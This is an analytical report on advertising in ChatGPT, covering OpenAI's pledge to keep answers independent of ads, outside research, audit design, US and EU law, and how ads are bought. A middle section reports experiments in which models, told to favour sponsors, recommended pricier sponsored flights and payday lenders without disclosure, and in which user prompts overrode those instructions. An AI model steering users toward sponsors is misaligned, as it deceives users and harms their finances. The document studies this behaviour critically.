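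If a company did sell such text, its users might not notice. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) describes a system that outside researchers built on ChatGPT to blend ads for relevant products into its replies. The ads lowered its performance by only about 2 percent on certain benchmarks, so ordinary quality tests would be a poor way to detect them.

Two small gaps remain. First, OpenAI uses a separate model to write a short introduction to each ad, although EconoTimes describes this text as neutral. Second, when a user selects "Ask ChatGPT" on an ad, the chat model reads the ad, which can affect what it writes next. The user has asked for this, but the pledge doesn't mention the exception.

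Separating the ad system from the chat model does less to prevent answers that favor advertisers. It keeps live bids away from the model, but OpenAI could favor advertisers without using the ad system. It could add an instruction to the system prompt, the text a company gives a model before the user's first message, or move advertisers up in the search results or product data that ChatGPT consults. Retailers already upload catalogs that OpenAI uses for both answers and ads. No evidence has emerged that OpenAI favors advertisers in any of these ways, but if it did, an accurate description of its ad software wouldn't reveal that.

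The pledge's wording also doesn't cover commissions, because a fee on purchases inside ChatGPT isn't an ad. But favoring shops that pay commissions would break Altman's promise never to take money to change placement.

OpenAI designs and trains ChatGPT before any conversation begins, so the separation has little bearing on whether commercial motives shape that work. Ads appear far more often when people ask about products, which gives OpenAI a financial reason to want more of those conversations. Suppose two versions of ChatGPT are equally good, but one more often ends advice about working from home with an offer to compare office chairs. If OpenAI chose that version because it brought in more ad revenue, advertising would have influenced a huge number of answers without any advertiser asking for it.

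Such a choice would be hard to tell apart from an innocent one, because many people want help with shopping. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights suggests that regulators could require regular independent audits and strict separation between the teams that optimize ads and the teams that align models. OpenAI's main posts about its ad principles describe a separation between ads and answers, but not between teams.

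Another of OpenAI's principles is "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." Every extra message is another chance to show an ad. At a CPM of $25, an impression earns 2.5 cents, so 100 million extra impressions a day would bring in $2.5 million. Although the ad system doesn't write replies, the people who train the chat model could reward it for flattering users or ending answers with tempting questions. The principle also covers only time, so a company could follow it and still optimize for how many people come back each day, which makes room for more ads too.

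### Experiments on models told to favor sponsors

Researchers have tested what models do when told to promote a company's sponsors. The researchers wrote the instructions themselves, and nothing suggests that OpenAI gives ChatGPT similar ones, so these experiments are not audits of ChatGPT's ads. But they show what answers biased toward sponsors might look like and how little it would take to produce them.

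*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models from seven families, including OpenAI's GPT models. Each model acted as a flight-booking assistant for a company that earned commission from certain airlines. The system prompt encouraged the model to favor those airlines but didn't require it to. In the main test, the model had to choose between a sponsored flight and an unsponsored one at roughly half the price. The researchers picked the sponsors at random in each trial so that a model's existing preference for an airline wouldn't distort the result. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user.

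Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. The average rate was 83 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50 percent for GPT-5.1 and 28 percent for Claude 4.5 Opus. Models were more likely to recommend it to users who seemed well off (64.1 percent) than to users who seemed poor (48.6 percent).

In another test, the user asked to book a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor. GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative 88 percent of the time, and in 89 percent of those cases it didn't disclose the sponsorship. The researchers found no false statements about the flights in any model's replies.

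The GPT models did better when a user asked for help with a math problem and the sponsors were study services, solving the problem without promoting anything. But when a user in financial trouble asked for advice and the sponsors were payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost, GPT-5.1 recommended them 71 percent of the time. Its system prompt had told it to promote them only when necessary for the user's benefit. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never recommended them.

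Wu and colleagues also tried telling the models to act only in the customer's interest. This lowered the rate of sponsored recommendations for many models, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended sponsored flights more often than before, in many cases more than 90 percent of the time. A company that told its chatbot to favor sponsors couldn't count on adding an instruction like this to protect users.

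To estimate how each model weighed the customer's interests against the company's, the researchers used a logistic model:

- Log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α − β × (extra cost ÷ user's wealth) + γ × commission

Here α is the model's starting preference for the sponsored flight, β is its sensitivity to the user's interests and γ is its sensitivity to the company's. Most models responded to the user's wealth, but less consistently to the commission.

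### The replication and the prompts that users can add

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Each experiment included 100 trials per model, and the rate of sponsored recommendations ranged from 17 to 81 percent. It averaged 46.9 percent for the open-weight models and 53.0 percent for OpenAI's two.

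The replication also supports the finding about wealth and commission. Raising the commission from 1 to 20 percent barely changed what GPT-3.5 Turbo recommended. Raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the rate of sponsored recommendations by about 80 percentage points. The model seems to have followed a cue to favor sponsors as long as the user could afford it, largely regardless of the company's profit.

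Maier and colleagues present their α for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.81, as a close match for the original 0.86. This comparison is doubtful because every α Wu and colleagues list lies between 0 and 1, which suggests that they converted the values to probabilities. On that scale, Maier and colleagues' log-odds of 0.81 would be 0.69. The raw rates are better evidence that the effect replicates.

The payday-loan result also needs some caution. Maier and colleagues found that the two OpenAI models promoted payday lenders in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models in 958 of 1,000. But they counted any reply that contained certain words, including "payday loan", so a warning against payday loans would count as a promotion. They read 30 replies and put the overcount below 2 percent, but 30 is too few to establish that, because even if none of them was miscounted, the true rate could be as high as about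 10 percent.

The replication's main addition was to test what users can do. The researchers added one of four short requests to the user's message and counted how often the models still recommended the sponsored flight:

| Request added by the user | Ten open-weight models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Ignore any instruction to favor sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
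| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The last request asks for a table but also tells the model to pick the cheapest flight, and the flight without a sponsor was always cheaper. Asking for the cheapest flight worked almost as well without a table, although the paper's title gives the table most of the credit. Users can therefore benefit from stating a clear criterion. This is easy for price and harder for something like a quiet hotel, where a model has more freedom to decide which option qualifies.

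The measured rates also depend on which model classifies the replies. Maier and colleagues had three language models classify the same 1,000 replies from the open-weight models, and the rates of sponsored recommendations were 47, 65 and 71 percent. The users' requests had a large effect with all three classifiers.

The two studies show that many models will favor a sponsor after a mild suggestion, often without telling the user. Answer independence therefore depends on OpenAI not instructing ChatGPT to favor sponsors, because the model may not refuse.

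### What outsiders have found in ChatGPT's answers

There seems to be no published audit that compares ChatGPT's answers with and without ads. The closest independent work addresses other questions. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examined who sees the ads. Lurie and her colleagues found that ads were clearly separated from answers in their simulated accounts. This supports one part of the pledge, but an answer can be biased even if the ad below it is separate.

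The marketing agency Seer Interactive claims that advertising changed ChatGPT's answers before OpenAI announced any ads. The agency's *ChatGPT Changed Their Algorithm 46 Days Before Announcing Ads* draws on 206,412 responses tracked for 43 brands between November 14, 2025 and January 22, 2026. Starting around December 1, average citations per response rose from 5.7 to 10.4. The brands' visibility, which seems to mean how often responses mentioned them, was 41.3 percent in late November, 46.2 percent in December and about 37 percent around the announcement.

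Seer concludes that OpenAI was building "credibility infrastructure" for ads and then making unpaid mentions scarce so that brands would pay. Its data may well show a real change in ChatGPT, but a statistical test showing that a difference is unlikely to be chance doesn't show whether the cause was advertising, a new model, a change to web search or the holiday shopping season.

Timing is especially weak evidence here. OpenAI had been preparing for ads for much of 2025, so almost any change to ChatGPT late that year would have come shortly before the announcement. Altman's "code red" in early December, which put improving ChatGPT ahead of advertising, explains changes that month at least as well.

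There are other problems:

- Seer has no control group. It could have tracked the same prompts on other chatbots, to see whether mentions of the brands changed there too.
- The reported loss of visibility for 55.8 percent of brands is 24 out of 43. If each brand were equally likely to rise or fall, at least 24 would fall more than a quarter of the time. (The average fall of 4.2 points is stronger evidence of a change.)
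- Seer treats both the rise in December and the fall in January as signs of preparation for ads. A theory that fits a rise and a fall equally well is hard to disprove.
- Seer treats growth in "advice" and "evaluation" queries as evidence that ChatGPT was prioritizing commercial topics. If the mix of prompts that Seer tracked had changed, that could have produced the same growth and might have altered brand visibility too.

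Seer also has an interest in the conclusion, since it uses the article to promote visibility tracking. A more convincing test would check whether brands that bought ads gained more mentions than similar brands that didn't. Seer's article doesn't make that comparison, and its data end before the first ads appeared.

### OpenAI's own evidence

On March 26, OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and low dismissal rates as evidence that the ads are doing no harm. On August 31, it added that its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience "have remained strong".

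OpenAI gave no numbers in either post. It also didn't explain what the trust metrics are, whom it surveyed or observed, whether it compared people who saw ads with people who didn't, or how small a change it could have detected. The last omission matters because fewer than 20 percent of users saw an ad on any given day in March. If trust fell by 5 points among those users and stayed the same among everyone else, the overall average would fall by less than 1 point, which OpenAI could easily miss or treat as noise.

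Better trust data still wouldn't settle whether ads influence answers. Trust metrics presumably measure what people believe about ChatGPT, so they wouldn't change if ads influenced answers in ways people didn't notice. Dismissal rates are even less relevant, because they measure how often people hide the ad box below the answer.

These figures are useful instead for judging whether ads annoy people enough to damage the product. OpenAI has a strong commercial reason to watch for that, and its rapid expansion of ads suggests it didn't find much of a problem.

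### Hitzig's argument about incentives

Zoë Hitzig, an OpenAI researcher for two years, resigned on February 9, the day the ads began. She explained her decision in a New York Times essay, which DT Next also carries as *OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit*. SiliconANGLE then reported her departure in *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026).

Hitzig doesn't think ads are unethical, and she expected the first version of ChatGPT's ads to follow OpenAI's principles. She worried about later versions, because the company was building a business that "creates strong incentives to override its own rules". She thought the stakes were unusually high because people had told ChatGPT about their health, relationships and religious beliefs, thinking it had no ulterior motive.

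Hitzig cites Facebook as a precedent. In its early years, the company promised that users would control their data and could vote on policy changes. It later abolished the votes, and the Federal Trade Commission found that privacy changes the company had presented as giving users more control actually made private information public. Hitzig blames gradual pressure from an advertising business that rewarded engagement.

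Hitzig also argued that OpenAI's principles might already be eroding. She cited reports that the company optimized for daily active users, and thought it probably did so by making the model more flattering. This is the weakest part of the essay, because she could be wrong about the flattery even if the reports are right. OpenAI's principle about time spent also doesn't mention daily active users.

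Hitzig proposed three alternatives:

- Cross-subsidies. Businesses that use AI to do valuable work once done by employees would pay a surcharge to fund free or cheap access for everyone else. American telecom companies already pay into a similar fund for rural and low-income customers.
- Binding oversight. A board of independent experts and users' representatives would have authority over which conversational data OpenAI can use for ads, what counts as a major policy change and what OpenAI tells users.
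- Independent control of data. A trust or cooperative with a legal duty to users would control their data. Hitzig's example is MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative whose members decide whether to share their health data with researchers.

Cross-subsidies would do the most to protect answers, because they could remove the need for ads. But if only OpenAI added a surcharge, its business customers could move to a competitor, so the idea probably requires an industry-wide rule. The other two proposals are mainly about data. A cooperative could stop OpenAI from using old chats to choose ads, but it might still be unable to tell whether ChatGPT favored an advertiser.

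OpenAI doesn't appear to have answered Hitzig directly. The closest it came was later that month, when its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, argued that "ads done right can be additive to a product experience" and asked for a few months to show it, according to *OpenAI COO says ads will be ‘an iterative process’*. This doesn't address Hitzig's worry about what the later iterations would look like. The Decoder added that a stock-market listing would increase the pressure on OpenAI to grow its revenue.

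Events since February partly support Hitzig's prediction. OpenAI has narrowed the list of topics that ads must avoid, started showing ads to logged-out users and let advertisers target people from uploaded lists. Each change either loosened a limit that OpenAI had described at or before launch or added a kind of targeting that it hadn't mentioned then. But OpenAI hasn't withdrawn its promise about answers, and no outsider has shown that the company broke it. Facebook's promises also took years to erode, so ten months is too short to reject Hitzig's prediction.

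### Whether Sponsored Agents strain the pledge

Since September, OpenAI has been testing Sponsored Agents, business-sponsored chatbots that open after a user clicks an ad. Read literally, the pledge covers "the answers ChatGPT gives you", so it doesn't cover answers from a hotel's agent, which is labeled and runs in a separate conversation. The January announcement had already mentioned that users might soon be able to ask an ad questions before buying.

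Letting users chat with an advertiser's agent makes it harder for the pledge to serve its purpose, which is to let people trust the advice they get in ChatGPT. Suppose someone asks ChatGPT which of two hotels is quieter, then clicks an ad for one of them and asks that hotel's agent the same question. Only ChatGPT's reply is supposed to be independent, and the user has to remember that throughout the conversation with the agent.

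The sponsor-steering experiments are more relevant to Sponsored Agents than to ordinary ads, because these agents work for a business. A labeled agent is less able to hide its sponsor, but it could still leave out a price or describe the sponsor's product in glowing terms. OpenAI could reduce this risk by testing agents on questions where the honest answer is that the user should buy something else.

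The pledge would be hard to uphold if an agent's claims carried over into the main chat. If a user asked ChatGPT to summarize the options there and it drew on what the hotel's agent had written, an ad would have influenced its answer. Keeping the two conversations separate should prevent this unless the user copies the agent's text into the main chat.

In August, OpenAI wrote that it would explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with people in ChatGPT. A native ad matches the form of the content around it. Ads become harder to keep visibly separate from ChatGPT's answers as they match those answers more closely.

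### An audit that would test the pledge

A good audit would measure the difference that Qiu and Mei describe, between ChatGPT's answers with commercial influence and its answers without. Outsiders could do part of this, but the cleanest version needs OpenAI's cooperation. It would work like this:

1. OpenAI randomly divides similar free accounts into a group with ads and a group without, and gives both the same model, tools and message limits. Comparing Free with Plus wouldn't be enough, because the plans differ in other ways. Free users who opt out of ads also get lower limits and fewer tools.
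2. The auditors hold the same conversations on both groups of accounts, covering products, services and subjects with no commercial side. Each conversation has several messages, because an ad below the first answer can influence only later ones.
3. They count how often ChatGPT recommends each brand, how it describes the brand and whether it mentions drawbacks. Several language models do the counting, and people check a large sample, since a single model can give a misleading rate.
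4. They compare the two whole groups, including conversations in the ad group that didn't get an ad.
5. They run the same test on a chatbot that they have secretly told to favor certain brands. If the method doesn't catch that chatbot, a clean result for ChatGPT means little.

Comparing whole groups avoids mistaking ad targeting for ad influence. OpenAI's system chooses ads to suit the conversation, so an answer that discusses cedar panels is more likely to have an ad for cedar panels below it. Comparing answers that have ads with answers that don't would therefore show more mentions of advertised products near the ads, even if the ads had no influence.

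The audit would need many conversations to detect a small effect. If ChatGPT recommends a brand in 20 percent of conversations without ads, the auditors would need about 6,500 conversations in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 22 percent. To detect a rise to 20.5 percent, they would need about 100,000 in each group. With 500 per group, they would probably miss a rise of 3 or 4 percentage points.

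If OpenAI told ChatGPT to favor all its advertisers, this comparison would miss the bias, because accounts with and without ads would get the same slanted answers. So the auditors would also recruit companies that hadn't yet advertised and choose at random which of them started a campaign first. Suppose the early starters went from appearing in 20 to 26 percent of answers, while the others went from 20 to 24 percent. The 4-point rise in both groups could come from a new model or the season, so the estimated effect of buying ads would be the remaining 2 points.

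Outsiders could run this part without OpenAI's help if enough companies agreed to join. The outsiders would have to use their own test prompts because, as Southern reported, advertisers can't see the queries that lead to their ads.

It is harder for outsiders to test whether OpenAI trains ChatGPT for commercial ends or to keep people using it longer. Auditors could give successive versions the same noncommercial prompts and count how often each one suggests a purchase, flatters the user or ends with another question. An increase wouldn't show OpenAI's motive, since the company might have found that people prefer those answers. To learn the motive, auditors would need internal records showing whether OpenAI used ad revenue, time spent or daily use to choose between versions.

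## Which laws apply and what officials have asked

Outside auditors can't make OpenAI hand over its internal records, but governments can try, and a coalition of American states demanded some in June 2026. Most of the laws that apply to ChatGPT's ads predate them. In the United States, these are mainly general bans on deceiving consumers, while Europe also has strict rules on personal data and very large online services. As of early December 2026, there appear to be no public lawsuits or enforcement actions over the ads themselves.

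### Deception under American law

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, treats a claim or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

In 2015 the FTC issued a policy on ads that don't look like ads. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) quotes its main rule: an ad that people can't recognize is deceptive if it makes them believe it is "independent, impartial, or not from the sponsoring advertiser itself". Later FTC guidance applied the same idea to chatbots. One of the five practices it warns against, according to the law firm Fenwick's *FTC Outlines Five Don'ts for AI Chatbots*, is inserting ads into a chat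 without making clear that they are paid content.

The standard ChatGPT ad should pass this test, because it is a labeled box outside the answer. *Advertising in AI Chatbots*, by the advertising-industry group NAI, reproduces a Volkswagen ad from May 2026 that fits this description. Sponsored Agents are a harder case. The FTC judges the overall impression an ad leaves, and a label at the top of a chat may not be enough if, twenty messages later, the user mistakes the agent's advice for ChatGPT's own.

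Section 5 also covers what OpenAI tells users about its ads. If ChatGPT favored advertisers while OpenAI promised that ads don't influence answers, the promise would be deceptive. OpenAI can change its principles, but it can't lawfully break them while still telling the public it follows them.

A less clear example is OpenAI's statement, on its help page for users, that it chooses ads using "information that stays within ChatGPT". OpenAI probably means that it doesn't pass the information on, but a reader could think that it uses no information from outside ChatGPT. That would be wrong, because advertisers can upload lists of customers to target.

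In July 2026 the FTC proposed a broader theory of deception by AI companies. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC argues that people expect AI systems to aim for accurate and objective answers, so a company may deceive them by secretly designing a system to pursue something else. The FTC was mainly worried about state laws, such as Colorado's, that might lead companies to alter answers. But its theory covers "ideological or other objectives", which presumably include earning money from sponsors.

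This would matter most for a chatbot whose maker had promised nothing about ads, since the FTC can already enforce OpenAI's explicit pledge. In its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the FTC adds that a company may avoid the problem by being truthful about its model's aims, though a line buried in the terms of service wouldn't be enough.

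The FTC may not be eager to bring such a case. Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence* reports that the agency has largely stopped suing AI companies over what their products can do. It also reopened and set aside its final order against Rytr, an AI writing assistant. A case about hidden advertising would be more traditional, so these actions are only weak evidence of how the FTC would treat one.

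### State privacy laws

Many states let people opt out of targeted advertising, but most of these laws define it as advertising based on what someone does on other companies' websites and apps. Ads based on activity within a company's own service usually don't count, so OpenAI can generally use a person's ChatGPT conversations to choose ads in ChatGPT without triggering this right. These opt-out rules don't require the personalization switch that OpenAI gives users.

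Uploaded customer lists are different because the data moves from one company to another. If a meal-kit company wants to send a Californian customer's email address to OpenAI for ad targeting, the customer probably has a right to stop it, but she has to make that request to the meal-kit company, not OpenAI.

PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data* reports that OpenAI accepts Global Privacy Control, an opt-out signal that a browser can send to the websites it visits. But sending the signal to OpenAI doesn't remove anyone from a list that a shop has already made.

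### New laws and bills on chatbots

States passed several chatbot laws in 2026, but they deal mostly with safety and with telling people that they are talking to a machine. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes these examples:

- Tennessee has since July barred AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals.
- Oregon will require "companion chatbots" to disclose that they are AI and to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts. Its law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and lets people sue for $1,000 per violation.
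- Nebraska's safety and transparency rules take effect in July 2027.

Colorado may go further. Digital Policy Alert's *Colorado Bill concerning requirements for an operator of a conversational artificial intelligence* classifies a law the governor signed on May 29 under "fair marketing and advertising practice", though that category could refer to how companies promote their chatbots rather than to ads inside them. Other legislators have also considered limits on ads, and Gluck and Fryc's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* has a separate column for advertising restrictions.

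The most relevant federal proposal is the *AI Advertising Disclosure Act* (2026), which Representative Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House on August 25. It would require chatbot operators to disclose when a "commercial arrangement" has influenced an answer. The disclosure would have to appear with or before the answer and be visible without scrolling. Operators would also have to keep a register of these arrangements and let users ask whether one had affected a response.

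The bill would change little about ChatGPT's ordinary ads, because they sit outside the answer and, if OpenAI is right, don't influence it. It could affect other parts of the business:

- Sponsored Agents would need disclosures, since their answers exist because a company pays for them.
- Answers that contain affiliate links or referral codes would need disclosures, even if the link came at the end.
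- Product catalogs might count. The bill's definition includes exchanges of data as well as money, and retailers supply catalogs that ChatGPT uses in its answers about shopping.

Users could sue for their actual losses or up to $1,000 per violation, whichever was greater, and a court could triple the award if the company acted knowingly. A hidden sponsorship that injured a million people could therefore cost a company $1 billion before any tripling.

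*Magaziner Introduces Bill to Require AI Chatbots and Search Results to Disclose* (2026), from the Office of Representative Seth Magaziner, supports the bill by citing a study in which "almost all" models favored sponsored flights over cheaper ones. This appears to be the experiment by Wu and colleagues. If so, "almost all" overstates the result, which was 18 of 23 models, and the researchers had encouraged the models to favor sponsors.

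Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, has proposed the Youth AI Privacy Act, which would ban chatbots from showing ads to minors, according to his office. The ban would go further than OpenAI's own promise to keep ads off accounts that it identifies as belonging to minors.

### The Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) puts its heaviest duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT has far more, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). On August 31, days after ads started in the EU, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine". The Commission's reason was that ChatGPT responds to users' questions, including by searching the web, according to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT earns search engine designation in the EU*.

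OpenAI has four months to comply with the extra duties, which don't apply yet. PPC Land puts the deadline at the end of December, while Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) puts it in January 2027. After the deadline, OpenAI could be fined up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover if it doesn't comply.

The DSA's main rules on advertising don't all cover the same services:

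| Rule | Services covered | How ChatGPT's ads compare |
|---|---|---|
| Label each ad, name the advertiser and whoever paid, and explain the main reasons for showing it | Online platforms | Ads have a label, the advertiser's name and an "About this ad" option |
| Don't use profiling to choose ads for people known with reasonable certainty to be minors | Online platforms | OpenAI shows no ads to accounts it identifies as under 18 |
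| Don't choose ads by profiling people with sensitive data, such as their health, religion or politics | Online platforms | Personalized ads aren't available in the EU |
| Keep a public archive of ads | Very large platforms and search engines | OpenAI will need one when its new duties begin |

The DSA defines an online platform as a service that stores its users' content and spreads it to the public, as a social network does. Because the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, the first three rules may not cover its ordinary chats. OpenAI would still have to label its ads, since other EU consumer law bans disguised advertising. But the DSA's specific bans on profiling could be weaker for ChatGPT than for Instagram. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) predicts that the Commission's supervision will settle many of the open questions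 in the coming months.

The archive could be very useful to outsiders, who have so far had to collect ads by typing prompts. It must show each ad, who paid for it, when it ran, how many people it reached and the main targeting criteria, and keep this information for a year after the ad last appeared. If context hints count as targeting criteria, which seems likely, anyone could look up which ads a company had aimed at "people thinking about leaving their job".

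The archive has to include an ad's content but can't include personal data about the people who saw it. OpenAI's automated tools complicate this, because a headline they write to suit one person's conversation might contain personal data about that person.

### Consent and the missing personalization

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal basis for using personal data. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's highest court rejected the argument that the company's interest in funding its service was enough to justify personalizing ads without consent. The ruling left social networks little alternative to asking users for consent to personalized ads.

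The court also said that when a company collects ordinary and sensitive data together and can't separate them, the stricter rules for sensitive data apply to all of it. This matters for a chatbot because one chat may contain both a shoe size and a diagnosis. In 2024 the court added that Meta couldn't use all its collected data for advertising without limits on time or type of data. Using years of past chats for advertising would raise the same issue.

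Turning off personalization avoids much of this difficulty, but a single conversation can still contain sensitive data. A system that chooses an ad based on a chat about cancer treatment is using health data even if it ignores every earlier chat. OpenAI's ban on ads in such conversations therefore helps it comply with European law as well as avoid upsetting users.

OpenAI hasn't explained why it launched in Europe without personalized ads, but the need for consent is a good explanation, especially since its EU privacy policy already describes asking for it. The law is a weaker explanation for the late start, since Brazil and Mexico got ads only days before the EU did. The United Kingdom, which kept a version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, got ads in June, and OpenAI's exclusion doesn't cover it. The exclusion does cover Switzerland, which is outside the EU and has its own data law, so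 OpenAI probably grouped some countries together for convenience. OpenAI also didn't wait to learn ChatGPT's status under the DSA.

### Markey's letters

Senator Edward Markey wrote to Sam Altman on January 22, six days after OpenAI announced the ads. He also wrote to the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Snap and xAI (Office of Senator Edward Markey, 2026). Markey (2026) called OpenAI's safeguards important but worried that companies could exploit people's emotional attachment to chatbots. He noted that the FTC had once warned about this but had since deleted the warning from its website.

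He asked OpenAI nine questions and wanted written answers by February 12. The ads started three days before that deadline. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a reply, but its later documents address many of the same points:

| Markey's question | What OpenAI has since disclosed |
|---|---|
| Will users get ads automatically, and can they opt out? | Eligible users get them by default. Free users can opt out by accepting lower limits, but Go subscribers have to change plans |
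| Will ChatGPT's answers include paid recommendations? | No |
| Will OpenAI use conversations to personalize ads? | Yes, if personalization is on |
| Will it use data from outside ChatGPT? | Advertisers can upload customer lists, but OpenAI doesn't currently use data from their websites to personalize ads for individuals |
| Will it use sensitive conversations for advertising? | It doesn't show ads near them. Its help page doesn't rule out using them to choose later ads |
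| Do any commercial agreements affect how it trains ChatGPT? | Advertisers can't "shape, rank, or alter" responses. The help page doesn't mention training |
| Has it tested whether recommendations mislead people? | It has reported on users' trust, without figures, but not on this |

The most important open question is whether sensitive conversations can influence the ads shown in later chats. Suppose a man tells ChatGPT in March that he has depression, then asks in April for a quiet place to spend a weekend. The second chat isn't sensitive, so it can carry an ad. OpenAI's help page doesn't make clear whether the first chat can help choose that ad when personalization is on. Markey called this kind of spillover "not only possible but predictable". The question also matters under state law, since states such as Virginia and Colorado require consent before a company uses sensitive health data.

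His question about training covers only agreements with other companies, not commercial choices OpenAI makes on its own.

### Investigations and lawsuits

New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on June 12 on behalf of a coalition of states. The subpoena sought documents on advertising, user engagement and retention, consumer and health data, and activities involving minors and older people, according to *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* (Méndez and Seetharaman, 2026). The coalition includes 42 state attorneys general, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is under investigation by 42 state attorneys general* (2026). ABA Journal's *State attorneys general open investigation into OpenAI, company says* reports that OpenAI confirmed the next day that the request covered advertising and promised to "engage constructively" with the states.

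This is the closest thing to an official investigation of the ads. The states asked about engagement as well as advertising, so they might learn whether commercial motives shape ChatGPT's answers. But a subpoena isn't a finding that OpenAI did anything wrong, and the public may never see the documents unless a state sues.

Eight states sued OpenAI on October 14, mainly over safety. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, they allege that OpenAI broke laws on unfair and deceptive trade practices by marketing ChatGPT as safe while speeding up its safety testing. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) notes that the suits followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety. If states found that OpenAI had broken its promises about ads, they could use the same kind of law without waiting for the FTC or a new statute.

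Private lawsuits have raised a separate privacy issue. PPC Land's *ChatGPT sued over secret data transfers to Meta and Google* (2026) covers a class action filed in May over trackers on ChatGPT's website. Top Class Actions (2026) describes similar claims under federal and California privacy law by Saje Lim, who accuses OpenAI of using Meta's and Google's code to disclose people's queries without consent.

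These claims aren't about the ads in ChatGPT, and most of the conduct in the case PPC Land covers took place before May 2026. But if the claims succeed, they would damage OpenAI's broader assurance that chats stay private. They may also worry advertisers, because shops that install OpenAI's pixel share their visitors' data in a similar way.

### Recommendations that nobody paid for

When ChatGPT recommends a product and nobody has paid for the recommendation, it generally isn't an advertisement and falls outside all these rules. The FTC's 2015 policy covers advertising, the DSA's definition requires payment, and Magaziner's bill requires a commercial arrangement.

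Suppose a ChatGPT answer includes the claim that HarborWest's cedar panels will last 40 years, and an ad for a rival's panels appears underneath. The user may well give the unlabeled claim more weight than the ad. The rival needs evidence for any claims in its ad, but HarborWest didn't write the claim about its own panels and may not know about it. If the claim is an unintentional error, the FTC's July proposal would generally treat it as a limit of the technology rather than as deliberate steering.

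People had trouble telling ads from other content in ChatGPT even before the ads began. Markey's letter recounts that in December 2025, users criticized ChatGPT for suggesting apps in a way that looked like advertising, and OpenAI denied that it was testing ads. If no one had paid for those suggestions, a rule that depends on payment wouldn't have required a label, even though they looked like ads.

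Payments that bypass OpenAI are an even harder case. A company can hire an agency to write web pages that make ChatGPT more likely to recommend it. Magaziner's bill defines a commercial arrangement as an exchange that "influences the content of an AI-generated response", and it doesn't require the chatbot's operator to be involved. Read literally, this definition could cover the agency's fee, which OpenAI would have no way of knowing about. The drafters may not have intended that, since the bill's separate definition of sponsored content does require a deal with the operator.

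EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026), a model law from a privacy group, defines an advertisement much more broadly, as any statement that "promotes the sale or use of a good or service". This could cover unpaid recommendations, including ChatGPT's honest answer to "Which tent should I buy?" If every recommendation had the same label, users couldn't tell which ones a company had paid for.

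## How advertisers buy and pay for ads

Businesses in dozens of countries can now buy ChatGPT ads online, and in most campaigns they bid for clicks or results such as sales. In February, OpenAI sold ads only to companies it had invited, asked them to commit around $200,000 and charged them for every impression. Advertisers have since reported very mixed results, and an independent study of online shops suggests that a click costs the shops much more than it is worth to them.

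### From invitations to open sale

| Date in 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|
| February 9 | Invited companies buy impressions at a CPM of about $60, with a minimum commitment of about $200,000 |
| April | The minimum falls to $50,000, CPMs drop and some advertisers can bid for clicks |
| May 5 | OpenAI opens Ads Manager and click bidding to US businesses and drops the minimum |
| August | Advertisers can optimize campaigns for conversions, and automatic bidding becomes the default for many |
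| September 11 | Amazon's advertising business becomes a way to buy ChatGPT ads |
| Early November | Magnite and PubMatic become buying channels too |

At first, OpenAI mainly approached "the biggest of the big" brands rather than agencies, according to Digiday's *ChatGPT enters the ad game. Now what?* OpenAI asked some of these brands to commit a share of their search advertising budgets. eMarketer's *ChatGPT $200K minimums for ad beta signals OpenAI’s push to monetize scale* reported that the test focused on categories like retail, streaming and internet services.

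Reports disagree about the first minimum spend. PPC Land (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed $200,000 to the trade magazine Adweek, but some agencies heard $250,000. The Keyword mentions requests as low as $100,000. OpenAI seems to have had an official figure and negotiated around it. The later $50,000 minimum applied only from April until May 5, when OpenAI removed it to attract smaller advertisers, according to Digiday's *OpenAI opens up ChatGPT ads manager to the U.S*.

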